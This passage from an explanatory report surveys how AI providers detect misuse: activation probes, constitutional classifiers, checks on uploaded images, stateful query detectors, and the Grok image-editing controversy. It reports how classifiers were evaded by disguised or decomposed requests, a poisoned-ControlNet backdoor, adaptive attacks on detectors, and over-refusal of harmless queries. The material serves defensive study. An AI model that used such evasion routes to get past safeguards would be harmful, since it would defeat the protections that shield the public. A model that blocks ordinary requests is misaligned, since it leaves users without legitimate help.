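*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit *w* and *b* on examples labelled harmful or harmless, so a probe of this kind is a content classifier, not an anomaly detector.

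Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes also detected trouble earlier than classifiers that read the text.

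Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. It estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 conversations in which hired testers had tried to extract information about weapons. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This nearly matched a classifier built from a small language model, which needs much more computation.

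The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But its mistakes overlapped less with the classifiers' mistakes than those did with each other, so averaging the probe's score with a classifier's worked better than using either alone.

A probe still needs labelled examples, which are scarce when a form of misuse is new. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Providers similarly have a few known cases of misuse and almost unlimited ordinary traffic. The experiments concerned spam and honesty, so the result may not carry over to screening prompts. If it does, a provider could have a working probe soon after the first few cases, and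 anomaly detection would lose some of its advantage against attacks that nobody has described yet.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented alternative to scoring how rare a prompt is. The "constitution" is a set of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model writes many example conversations from these rules, and the classifiers learn from them. The first version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

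Further testing showed that attackers could get past this version by disguising a request so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Two of these disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker who evaded the classifiers this way got a less capable assistant.

The successor system evaluates the prompt and the answer together. A probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block. Because the probe never blocks anything on its own, it can flag many harmless conversations without users noticing.

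| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic over one month |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1%, if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic |

Anthropic measured all these figures itself. The first column comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where 0.38 points amounts to about 19 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which a classifier scored live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted everything the system flagged, including any requests that were harmful. The figure is better read as an upper limit on refusals of harmless queries as a share of all traffic.

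The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The clearer gain is in computation, since the final system needs only 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one.

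The evidence on robustness is weaker than the amount of testing suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the previous design. At the previous design's rate, they would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so they would find one or none about half the time by chance.

These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and deliberately set them to block some requests that it considered harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin, and says that blocks on debugging, patch management or malware analysis are likely to be false positives within it. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions would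 fall back to a weaker model, and an immunologist's complaint that standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a test in which the question "What is protein?" triggered them, although the model soon answered it normally. The earlier 0.05% is a share of queries, so it can't be compared directly with a share of sessions, but it plainly doesn't describe Fable 5. Any such rate can go out of date, as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns, because the provider can retune the classifier without changing the model.

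A provider can accept more false alarms if a flag doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. The rating names the kind of harm, gives a priority for human review and adds a one-sentence explanation, so a reviewer learns more from it than from a perplexity of 1,000. It is used only to flag conversations for investigation (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*), and other safeguards do the blocking. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that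 both missed.

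## Checking uploaded images, masks, control maps and voice samples

A text-only filter can't detect a problem that lies in the uploaded image. "Put her in a swimsuit" is a reasonable prompt when a clothing shop uploads a photo of a model it hired, but abusive when a teenager uploads a classmate's school portrait. The prompt's perplexity and embedding can't distinguish the two requests because the text is identical. With voice cloning, the script may be an ordinary sentence about a bank transfer, and the harm comes from whose voice is cloned.

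Pictures and sound also give an attacker more room than words do. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers, and nobody would notice if each changed by one part in 255. The encoder, the network that turns the picture into an embedding, combines all of them. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total effect grows only with the square root of their number. But an attacker can choose changes that all push the embedding in the same direction, and their effect grows in proportion to their number. In a very simple encoder that weights all three million numbers equally, such changes have about 1,700 times the effect of random ones. Real encoders are more complicated, but the same thing happens in them, so a picture can look like a lighthouse to a person while the model encodes something else. Researchers have got manipulated reference images past image-safety filters.

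Providers can choose from several checks, and only two of them are anomaly detection.

| Check | What it compares the upload with | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hashing | A list of known illegal images | Matching |
| Content classifier | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Classification |
| Transformation consistency | A slightly altered copy of the same upload | Anomaly detection |
| Mask and control-map fit | The source image | Anomaly detection |
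| Face and voice recognition | Stored faces and voices | Matching |
| Provenance metadata | A digital signature in the file | Matching |

### Known illegal images, and new ones

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture that changes little when the picture changes little. In a toy version, a program shrinks the picture to nine grey cells, averages their brightness, and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for the others. Suppose the brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are 200, 180 and 60 in the top row, 190, 90 and 40 in the middle row, and 70, 50 and 30 in the bottom row. The average is about 101, so the hash is 110 100 000. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ.

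| Picture | Hash | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| A copy with every cell 20 points brighter | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| A copy with a white caption in the bottom right cell | 110 100 001 | 1 |
| An unrelated picture | 001 011 010 | 7 |

The check takes a picture and returns the nearest entry on the list, along with its distance. If the distance is at or below a threshold, the service treats the upload as a copy.

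Real hashes are longer. If each bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures with 64-bit hashes would differ in 32 bits on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer differences would be about one in 100 million. But the service compares each upload with every hash on its list, so with a million entries, an innocent picture has about a 1% chance of matching at least one. Lowering the threshold from 10 differences to 5 reduces that chance to about one in two million, but the check then misses more altered copies. The hashes of real pictures are also more alike than random bits would be, so a provider has to measure false matches on its own traffic.

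Matching uploads against a list of known harmful images can miss a heavily altered copy, because it may differ from the original by more than any workable threshold allows. The larger gap is that the list contains only images somebody has already found, so a newly made image passes however harmful it is.

Classifiers can detect some of the images that fingerprint matching misses. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* explains that it examines visual characteristics, so it can find new or modified images that have no fingerprint on a list. Human reviewers use its risk scores to decide what to look at first.

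The available figures come from OpenAI and its partners. OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive as before (1 / 0.52 = 1.9). The reduction in false alarms depends on what share of the old tool's flags were correct. If 10% were correct, 1,000 flags included 900 false alarms, and the new tool's 520 flags would include 420. If 40% were correct, false alarms would fall from 600 to 120. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless uploads.

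The partners measured different things. At fal, which hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, but this figure doesn't measure how much the classifier missed. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This true-positive rate doesn't account for false alarms. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier.

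### Changing the upload slightly and encoding it again

A consistency check exploits the fragility of many manipulations. The service makes a copy of the upload, compresses it a little or adds faint noise, and encodes both versions. With *x* for the upload, *T*(*x*) for the altered copy and *e* for the encoder, the score is

*s* = cos( *e*(*x*), *e*(*T*(*x*)) )

Mild compression barely changes the embedding of an ordinary photograph of a lighthouse, so the photograph might score 0.98. A hidden manipulation often depends on exact pixel values, which compression disturbs, so the embedding moves and the score might fall to 0.7. As with perplexity, the provider can set the threshold using only ordinary uploads. The same check works on a voice sample, with a little background noise in place of compression.

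The check requires one more pass through the encoder, which takes little compute compared with generating a picture. The service has to use the same encoder as its generator or filter, because a manipulation aimed at one encoder may barely affect another.

Some manipulations survive mild changes to the image, and an attacker who knows about the check can design one that does. As with the early perplexity filters, the measured detection rate therefore applies only to the manipulations tested. False alarms probably come from pictures whose meaning lies in fine detail, such as a page of small print, a woven fabric or pixel art. A provider could instead skip flagging and always give the generator the compressed copy. That would weaken some manipulations and avoid false alarms, but every user's images would lose a little detail.

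### Masks and control maps that don't fit

A mask should have the same dimensions as its source image and mark a plausible region. A service can test this with simple checks of the mask's dimensions, the share of the image it covers, and whether it marks one patch or thousands of scattered dots.

For an edge map, the service can extract its own edges from the source image and compare them with the map that the user supplied. A common score divides the edge pixels that the two maps share by all the edge pixels that appear in either. If the user's map has 10,000 edge pixels, the service's has 9,000 and they share 8,000, the score is

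8,000 / (10,000 + 9,000 − 8,000) = 0.73

A low score means that the map came from somewhere else or that someone changed it. This is often innocent. For example, an architect may erase a wall from the edge map to get a picture of the room without it. Many control maps, such as hand-drawn scribbles and pose skeletons, never had a source image, so the check has nothing to compare them with.

A mask can fit a photograph perfectly and still be part of a harmful request. If a mask follows the outline of a woman's dress, for example, whether the request is harmful depends on what the user asks for inside that outline. A mask may be most useful as an input to the content classifier, which can then check what the user wants to replace. A classifier can also examine a control map as a picture, because the outline of a sexual scene can be recognisable without colour or texture.

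### Faces, voices and proof of consent

Face and voice recognition also compare embeddings, but they use networks trained to place samples from the same person close together. The service first checks whether the upload contains a face or a voice. If it does, the service can compare its embedding with that of the account holder's verified sample, or search a list of protected people, such as politicians and celebrities.

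False matches increase with the length of the list, as they do with hashes. If the recogniser confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through 10,000 protected faces will wrongly match about 1% of people who aren't on it. The list also leaves out private people, such as a classmate or a former partner. To protect them, the provider would have to ask for proof of consent whenever a realistic face isn't the account holder's, which would burden everyone who retouches a family photograph.

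Consent is easier to prove for a voice. The service can display a random sentence and ask the speaker to read it aloud, then check the words and compare the new recording with the sample. An old recording won't contain the sentence, but a synthetic voice can read it, so the check becomes less useful as voice cloning improves unless the service can also tell live speech from generated speech.

Consent also applies only to a specific use. A woman who agreed to let a friend brighten her portrait has not agreed to a nude version, and no recogniser can detect which edit she agreed to. Stored faceprints and voiceprints are themselves sensitive, so keeping them creates a privacy risk.

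### Reading where a file came from

Some cameras and image generators attach provenance metadata, a record of which device or program made a file and which edits followed. A digital signature protects the record. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. Checking an uploaded file for this metadata gives one of three results: a valid record, a record that doesn't match its signature, or no record.

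A missing provenance record means little, because many apps discard metadata when they resize a picture. A valid record can show that an upload came from an AI generator, or that a news photograph is the version the agency published, but not that the person in the picture agreed to an edit. Even a stolen photograph can carry a valid signature.

### When the model itself carries the trigger

All of these checks rely on the upload being the source of the danger. In a backdoor attack, someone has altered the model beforehand so that a particular mark in the input, the trigger, produces an output the attacker chose. Truong and colleagues class this separately from attacks that use crafted inputs on an unmodified model. The difference matters for input checks because the triggering input can be quite ordinary.

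Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, planted a backdoor in a ControlNet, an add-on network that makes a diffusion model follow a control map. A ControlNet normally learns from pairs of control maps and matching pictures. In the poisoned pairs, the map contained a logo and the picture was pornographic. After ordinary training, the network had learned to produce that picture whenever the logo appeared, whatever the prompt.

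Each network trained on 1,000 images. The figures show how often the trigger worked, as a percentage of test images, for two versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator:

| Training images | Base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (varied objects) | Version 1.5 | 91 | 100 | 89 |
| ImageNet (varied objects) | Version 2 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | Version 1.5 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
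| CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | Version 2 | 98 | 74 | 92 |

Ten poisoned pairs, or 1% of the 1,000 pictures, were often enough. Adding more did not always strengthen the attack. The test sets had only 100 images, but chance alone can hardly explain a fall from 98% to 74%, so the result probably varies between training runs.

Lapid and Dubin describe the attack as imperceptible in the raw inputs. That seems too strong for the trigger they tested, which was their company's logo covering 10% of the image. A person would see the logo but might not find it suspicious, since many photographs have one in the corner. A fit check would probably pass it too, because the edge map comes from a photograph that contains the logo, so the map and the photograph match.

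An output filter would have done better, because Lapid and Dubin counted an attack as successful only if a pornography classifier scored the result above 0.7. The same classifier could therefore have blocked every success. A pornography classifier would not help if the attacker's chosen picture were political disinformation. The backdoor also depended on the weight of the control map. In models with 5% poisoned data, it hardly worked below a weight of 0.4, but a low weight gives the user less control over the layout.

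The better defence is to vet a ControlNet before installing it. According to Lapid and Dubin, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 1,100 ControlNets, and anyone can upload one with little or no verification. Looking for a suspicious mark in the input image may not be enough, because the trigger can be the artistic style of the whole image. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such a trigger in *Gungnir* and report that existing backdoor detectors rarely caught it.

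### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. In the controversy over Grok in January 2026, people had used the feature to undress others in photographs, which required neither a manipulated picture nor a poisoned model.

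Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how Grok users uploaded ordinary photos that people had posted online, or pointed Grok to them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that one user turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Three teenagers in Tennessee have filed a lawsuit alleging that abusers made illegal material from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

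The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, used an AI-assisted analysis to class 12,995 of 20,000 sampled Grok images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days, that is about 3 million, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Neither estimate specifically counts edited photographs. The CCDH did not examine the original pictures or the prompts, as The Independent notes, so it could not tell how many images began as a photograph of a real person.

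X introduced the restrictions in stages. It admitted failures in its safeguards on 2 January, according to Pulso SLP's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). Newswav reported that X limited the editing feature to paying users on 9 January, and Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) also dates the first limits to that week. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that the new rule also applied to subscribers and that X began blocking some image generation by location.

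The new rules left gaps. Gizmodo reported that they differed depending on whether a user tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab, and TechSpot (2026) cites reports that the block was easy to bypass. The same announcement limited image editing through Grok on X to subscribers, but Molla, in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, edited an image without a subscription. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

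Most of the checks on uploads would have found nothing wrong with the girl's selfie. It was not on any list of illegal images, nobody had tampered with its pixels, and its metadata, if it had any, would have been genuine. Requiring consent for edits to other people's faces addresses the problem directly, as does judging the photograph together with the instruction. In November, X said that its classifiers examine every prompt before generation and every output afterwards. Pulso SLP's account of the statement does not mention the uploaded photograph. An output filter that checks only the generated image of a woman in a bikini may be unable to distinguish an invented character from a real person who was wearing a coat in the original.

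Removing images afterwards was a poor substitute for checking uploads. In the CCDH's sample, 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on 15 January, and Engadget reports that pictures remained available at their direct URLs even after X removed the posts.

#### What the regulators did

Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, in part to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 15 January Ofcom called X's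 changes a "welcome development" but kept the investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but had issued no provisional findings. It could not investigate how people created images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. But after discussions with Ofcom in January, xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothes in the app too.

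In January, the European Commission also opened an investigation into how X had assessed and limited Grok's risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced an outcome when she wrote in early December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

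On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, accusing it of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. The courts have not decided the claims, according to Libnanews' *Grok* (2026).

#### What a limit or a paywall could do

A cap on images per account would have restrained the heaviest users, including anyone who made hundreds of pictures of the same victim, but one request is enough to do the harm, as with the fake bribe. A cap would also have done much less to reduce the total. Three million images in 11 days is about 273,000 a day. With a cap of five images a day, 55,000 accounts could have made that many, fewer than one in a thousand of the 83.5 million monthly users that Vergnolle cites for Grok.

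The paywall probably deterred people who would have joined in as a joke, and it made extra accounts more expensive. But it didn't limit what subscribers could do with the feature. Between 9 and 14 January, they could still request the pictures that X had stopped free users from requesting.

Limiting the number of forbidden attempts suits this kind of misuse better than limiting the number of pictures. When ChatGPT flags an attempt to find child abuse material, OpenAI now removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it can close the account or report the user to the authorities. The suspension works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

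A paywall also connects an account to payment details, which could help the police identify an abuser if useful information reaches them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI* (2026) describes Oregon's allegation that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such reports, but that fewer than 13,500 were usable at first. The others allegedly lacked basic information, such as location details.

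## Comparing a request with earlier ones

A check that judges each upload alone can't detect that somebody has sent almost the same picture a thousand times. The first detectors that compared uploads with one another were built to protect image classifiers, programs that return a label, such as "dog", for each picture. An attacker who wants a wrong label but can't examine the classifier's weights usually changes a picture slightly, checks the label and repeats this thousands of times. If the search succeeds, it produces an adversarial example, a picture that looks much the same to a person but gets the wrong label. Whether or not the search succeeds, the attacker has sent a long series of near-copies, which ordinary users have little reason to do.

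### The nearest earlier requests from one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, described a detector that handles each new picture in four steps:

1. It encodes the picture as an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. It measures the distance from this embedding to each embedding already stored for the same account, and averages the *k* smallest distances.
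3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the request and clears the account's store. The provider can then ban the account.
4. Otherwise, it adds the new embedding to the store.

With *x* for the new picture, *e* for the encoder and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ for the *k* nearest earlier pictures, the score is

(1/*k*) Σ |*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*ᵢ)|

Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 0.5 and the account has already sent five pictures:

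| New picture | Distances to the five earlier pictures | Mean of the three smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.1, 4.0 | 0.3 | Flagged |
| B | 0.2, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 4.0 | 2.0 | Passed |

Picture B passes even though it nearly repeats an earlier one, so a user can send the same photograph twice without trouble.

Chen and colleagues set *k* to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary small pictures. A larger *k* allows a more generous threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the detector can't flag anything until the account has sent *k* pictures.

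The team tested the detector against two standard attacks. Both always succeeded, but one set off 288 flags on average and the other 6,377. Each attack was flagged about once every 51 requests, which is as often as the design allows, because the store has to refill with 50 pictures after every flag. If the attacker loses an account with each flag, even the first attack needs hundreds of accounts, so the protection depends on the price of another account, as it does with a rate limit. The most effective attack the team designed against its own detector still set off 97 flags for each success.

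The detector offers no protection against an adversarial example that the attacker prepared on a different model.

### One store for every account

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids the dependence on accounts by comparing each picture with those from all users. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window of 20 values along the picture and computes a hash at each position. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and so produces 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 of them, chosen by numerical order, as the picture's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, the service rejects the request.

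Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so the fingerprint usually keeps nearly all of its 50. The hashes are one-way, so it is hard to recover the pixels from them. They also include a secret random number, so an attacker can't calculate a fingerprint in advance.

| | Nearest-neighbour detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a picture with | The same account's pictures | Everybody's pictures |
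| Memory per picture | About 0.5 kilobytes | About 1.6 kilobytes |
| Search time | Grows with the store | Nearly constant |
| Near-copies needed for a flag | 50 | 1 |
| Response | Clears the store; the provider can ban the account | Rejects the request |

Blacklight's fingerprints use about three times as much memory as the nearest-neighbour detector's embeddings, but a million of them need only about 2 gigabytes. Blacklight's main advantage is speed. It looks for identical hashes, which the service can find using an index, whereas the nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to every stored embedding. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight could search 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

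Blacklight's shared store also makes a second account less useful to an attacker. Under the nearest-neighbour detector, a banned attacker can continue from a new account because its store is empty, whereas Blacklight still matches the new account's pictures to those the old account sent. But the provider has to pool its customers' requests, which creates the privacy risk that Carlini and colleagues saw in pooling queries to defend against model extraction.

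In tests with five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It first flagged four of the attacks within seven requests on average, and the fifth within 48. When the service rejected flagged requests, no attack succeeded within 100,000 requests. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

Li and colleagues also ran both detectors on the same small pictures, against attackers who carried on after being caught. These attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the nearest-neighbour detector and never against Blacklight. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged under 2% of the attack requests, which is expected, since it can flag at most one request in 51. But the comparison assumes that new accounts are free, while Chen and colleagues designed their detector to make attackers pay for many accounts.

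### Testing the pattern of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) had already used an account's history against a different threat, the copying of a model through its answers. It measures the distances between the pictures an account sends and raises an alarm if those distances don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Suppose an ordinary user's distances form a bell curve around 10, with most between 6 and 14. Someone copying the model may send some ordinary pictures and then many slightly altered versions of them. The altered versions add a second cluster of distances, perhaps around 1, so the distances no longer form a bell curve. PRADA checks the whole distribution, so it can detect the copying even if no single request looks suspicious.

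Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives, but that result depended on how those attacks chose their pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA still works well against attacks that generate altered pictures, but not against several newer attacks. In one test, the attacker sent ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, and PRADA could not reliably tell the distances between them from those between harmless requests. Much distillation of language models also relies on ordinary requests.

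### Why better detection brings more false alarms

A generous similarity threshold catches more attacks, but it also matches more pictures that have nothing to do with one another. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well any such detector can do:

detection rate ≤ P( |*δ*| ≤ *R* × *M* / (1 − *α*) )

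Here *δ* is the random change that the attacker makes to a picture, and *M* is the average distance between two ordinary pictures. The false-positive rate, *α*, is the chance that two ordinary pictures count as a match. *R* is 1 if the encoder stretches all distances equally, and larger if it stretches some more than others.

The proof has two steps. First, a provider that tolerates only a small *α* can't set the threshold too high, or too many ordinary pictures would match. This limits the size of change that the detector can recognise to the expression on the right of the inner inequality. Second, the detector misses any attack picture that differs from the original by more than this limit, so the detection rate can't exceed the share of attack pictures within the limit.

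The formula gives only a loose limit. If *R* is 1 and *M* is 10, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit only slightly, from 10.10 to 10.01. The experiments are better evidence of a practical trade-off. Using up to a million pictures from each of two collections, Hooda and colleagues found that a higher detection rate always meant more false matches, and that the trade-off got worse as the attacker's pictures became more varied.

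Later adaptive attacks defeated fixed similarity thresholds. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight, which uses such a threshold. The paper's own detector analyses whole sequences of related requests, and it cut the attackers' success rate to 4.08%.

### Near-copies in ordinary creative use

In the formula, the ceiling falls in proportion to *M*. All these detectors assume that *M* is large, because unrelated people send a classifier unrelated photographs. This assumption is much weaker for generative models, where repetition is normal. An illustrator may upload a sketch of a harbour and ask for warmer light, then a smaller boat, then the first boat again. Each request contains the same picture and nearly the same words. Blacklight would reject the second upload, and the nearest-neighbour detector would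 flag the illustrator at about the 51st.

Software produces near-identical requests even faster. A shop that wants descriptions of 3,000 products may send the same 200-word instruction for each one, changing only the product's name. Since the name is a small part of the text, the requests' embeddings will probably be very close together.

A better encoder wouldn't solve this problem, because the requests are similar. If one session in twenty included more than 50 revisions of the same picture, a perfect nearest-neighbour detector would flag 5% of sessions. Blacklight's false-positive rate of less than 0.1% comes from collections of separate photographs, so it doesn't indicate how often a detector would flag people revising their work.

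A provider could instead compare new requests only with those it has already refused or found suspicious. The comparison would then match all thirty of someone's rewordings of a refused request but none of the illustrator's sketches. The provider would also need to store far fewer requests. But people also reword requests that were refused by mistake. If a content filter wrongly refuses a nurse's question about an overdose, the nurse will probably ask again in different words, and the detector may treat the second question as further evidence of misuse. Similarity to a refused request therefore seems to justify a closer check rather than an automatic ban.

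### Harmful projects whose requests look unrelated

Similarity checks can also miss a harmful project, because its requests may have little in common. In one case that OpenAI reported in 2025, people used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. A detector of near-copies will find nothing in such a history, and a content filter that checks each prompt separately will probably pass every one.

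Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced a test for this problem, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wanted questions that a weak model can't answer and that a strong model could answer but refuses to. Otherwise an attacker would have no need to get round the strong model's safeguards.

To build the set, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, into more harmful ones. They then applied three filters:

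- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, since no expert checked which one was correct.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question.
- Two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The filters left 50 biology questions, and the team made another 15 on cybersecurity. There were 4,800 biology candidates according to the main text and 7,500 according to an appendix, so at most about 1% passed the filters.

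The simulated attacker had a weak model with no safeguards and could send up to twelve requests per question to a strong model. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of them, because it refused nearly all the others. When the attacker sought the same information through harmless-looking requests, the figure rose to 50.6%. The best jailbreak the team tried reached only 18.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of right answers rose from 3.0% to 46.0%.

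The strong model adds less when the attacker already has a good one. When the attacker used Qwen3-235B, a much better open model, instead of the weak one, it scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help. Monitoring a leading model's users will therefore give less protection as freely available models improve.

#### How well the defences did

The team first tested Llama Guard, a content classifier from Meta, on one prompt at a time, then tested two defences that draw on a user's history. The first used a rolling window of up to about 100 of the user's latest prompts. This worked well when many of those prompts were harmful, but older evidence dropped out of the window as new prompts arrived.

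The second was a buffer. A classifier scores every prompt, and the buffer keeps the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. With each new prompt, a language model reads the whole buffer and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If it decides so, the service refuses all the user's further requests.

The results below are AUC values. An AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reported buffer figures only for the divided tasks.

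| Detector | Jailbreaks | Divided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard as released, single prompts | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard trained on these attacks, single prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Trained Llama Guard with the buffer | – | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B without the buffer | – | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B with the buffer | – | 0.86 |

The buffer helped the trained Llama Guard only slightly but helped Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, much more, which suggests that connecting the prompts takes more reasoning than classifying them one by one. Even at 0.86, a harmful user gets a lower score than a harmless one in about one comparison out of seven. False alarms also rose considerably for every detector when harmful prompts were only a small part of a user's history.

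The team assumed that the provider could trace all of an attacker's requests to one user, and did not test attackers who switch accounts. It argued that switching costs money and may itself look unusual. The harmless prompts came from WMDP questions rather than ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how often the buffer would flag a novelist or a biology teacher. The team also tested the detectors on randomly assembled histories, which doesn't show how far an attacker would get before the first flag.

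### Monitoring whole conversations and accounts

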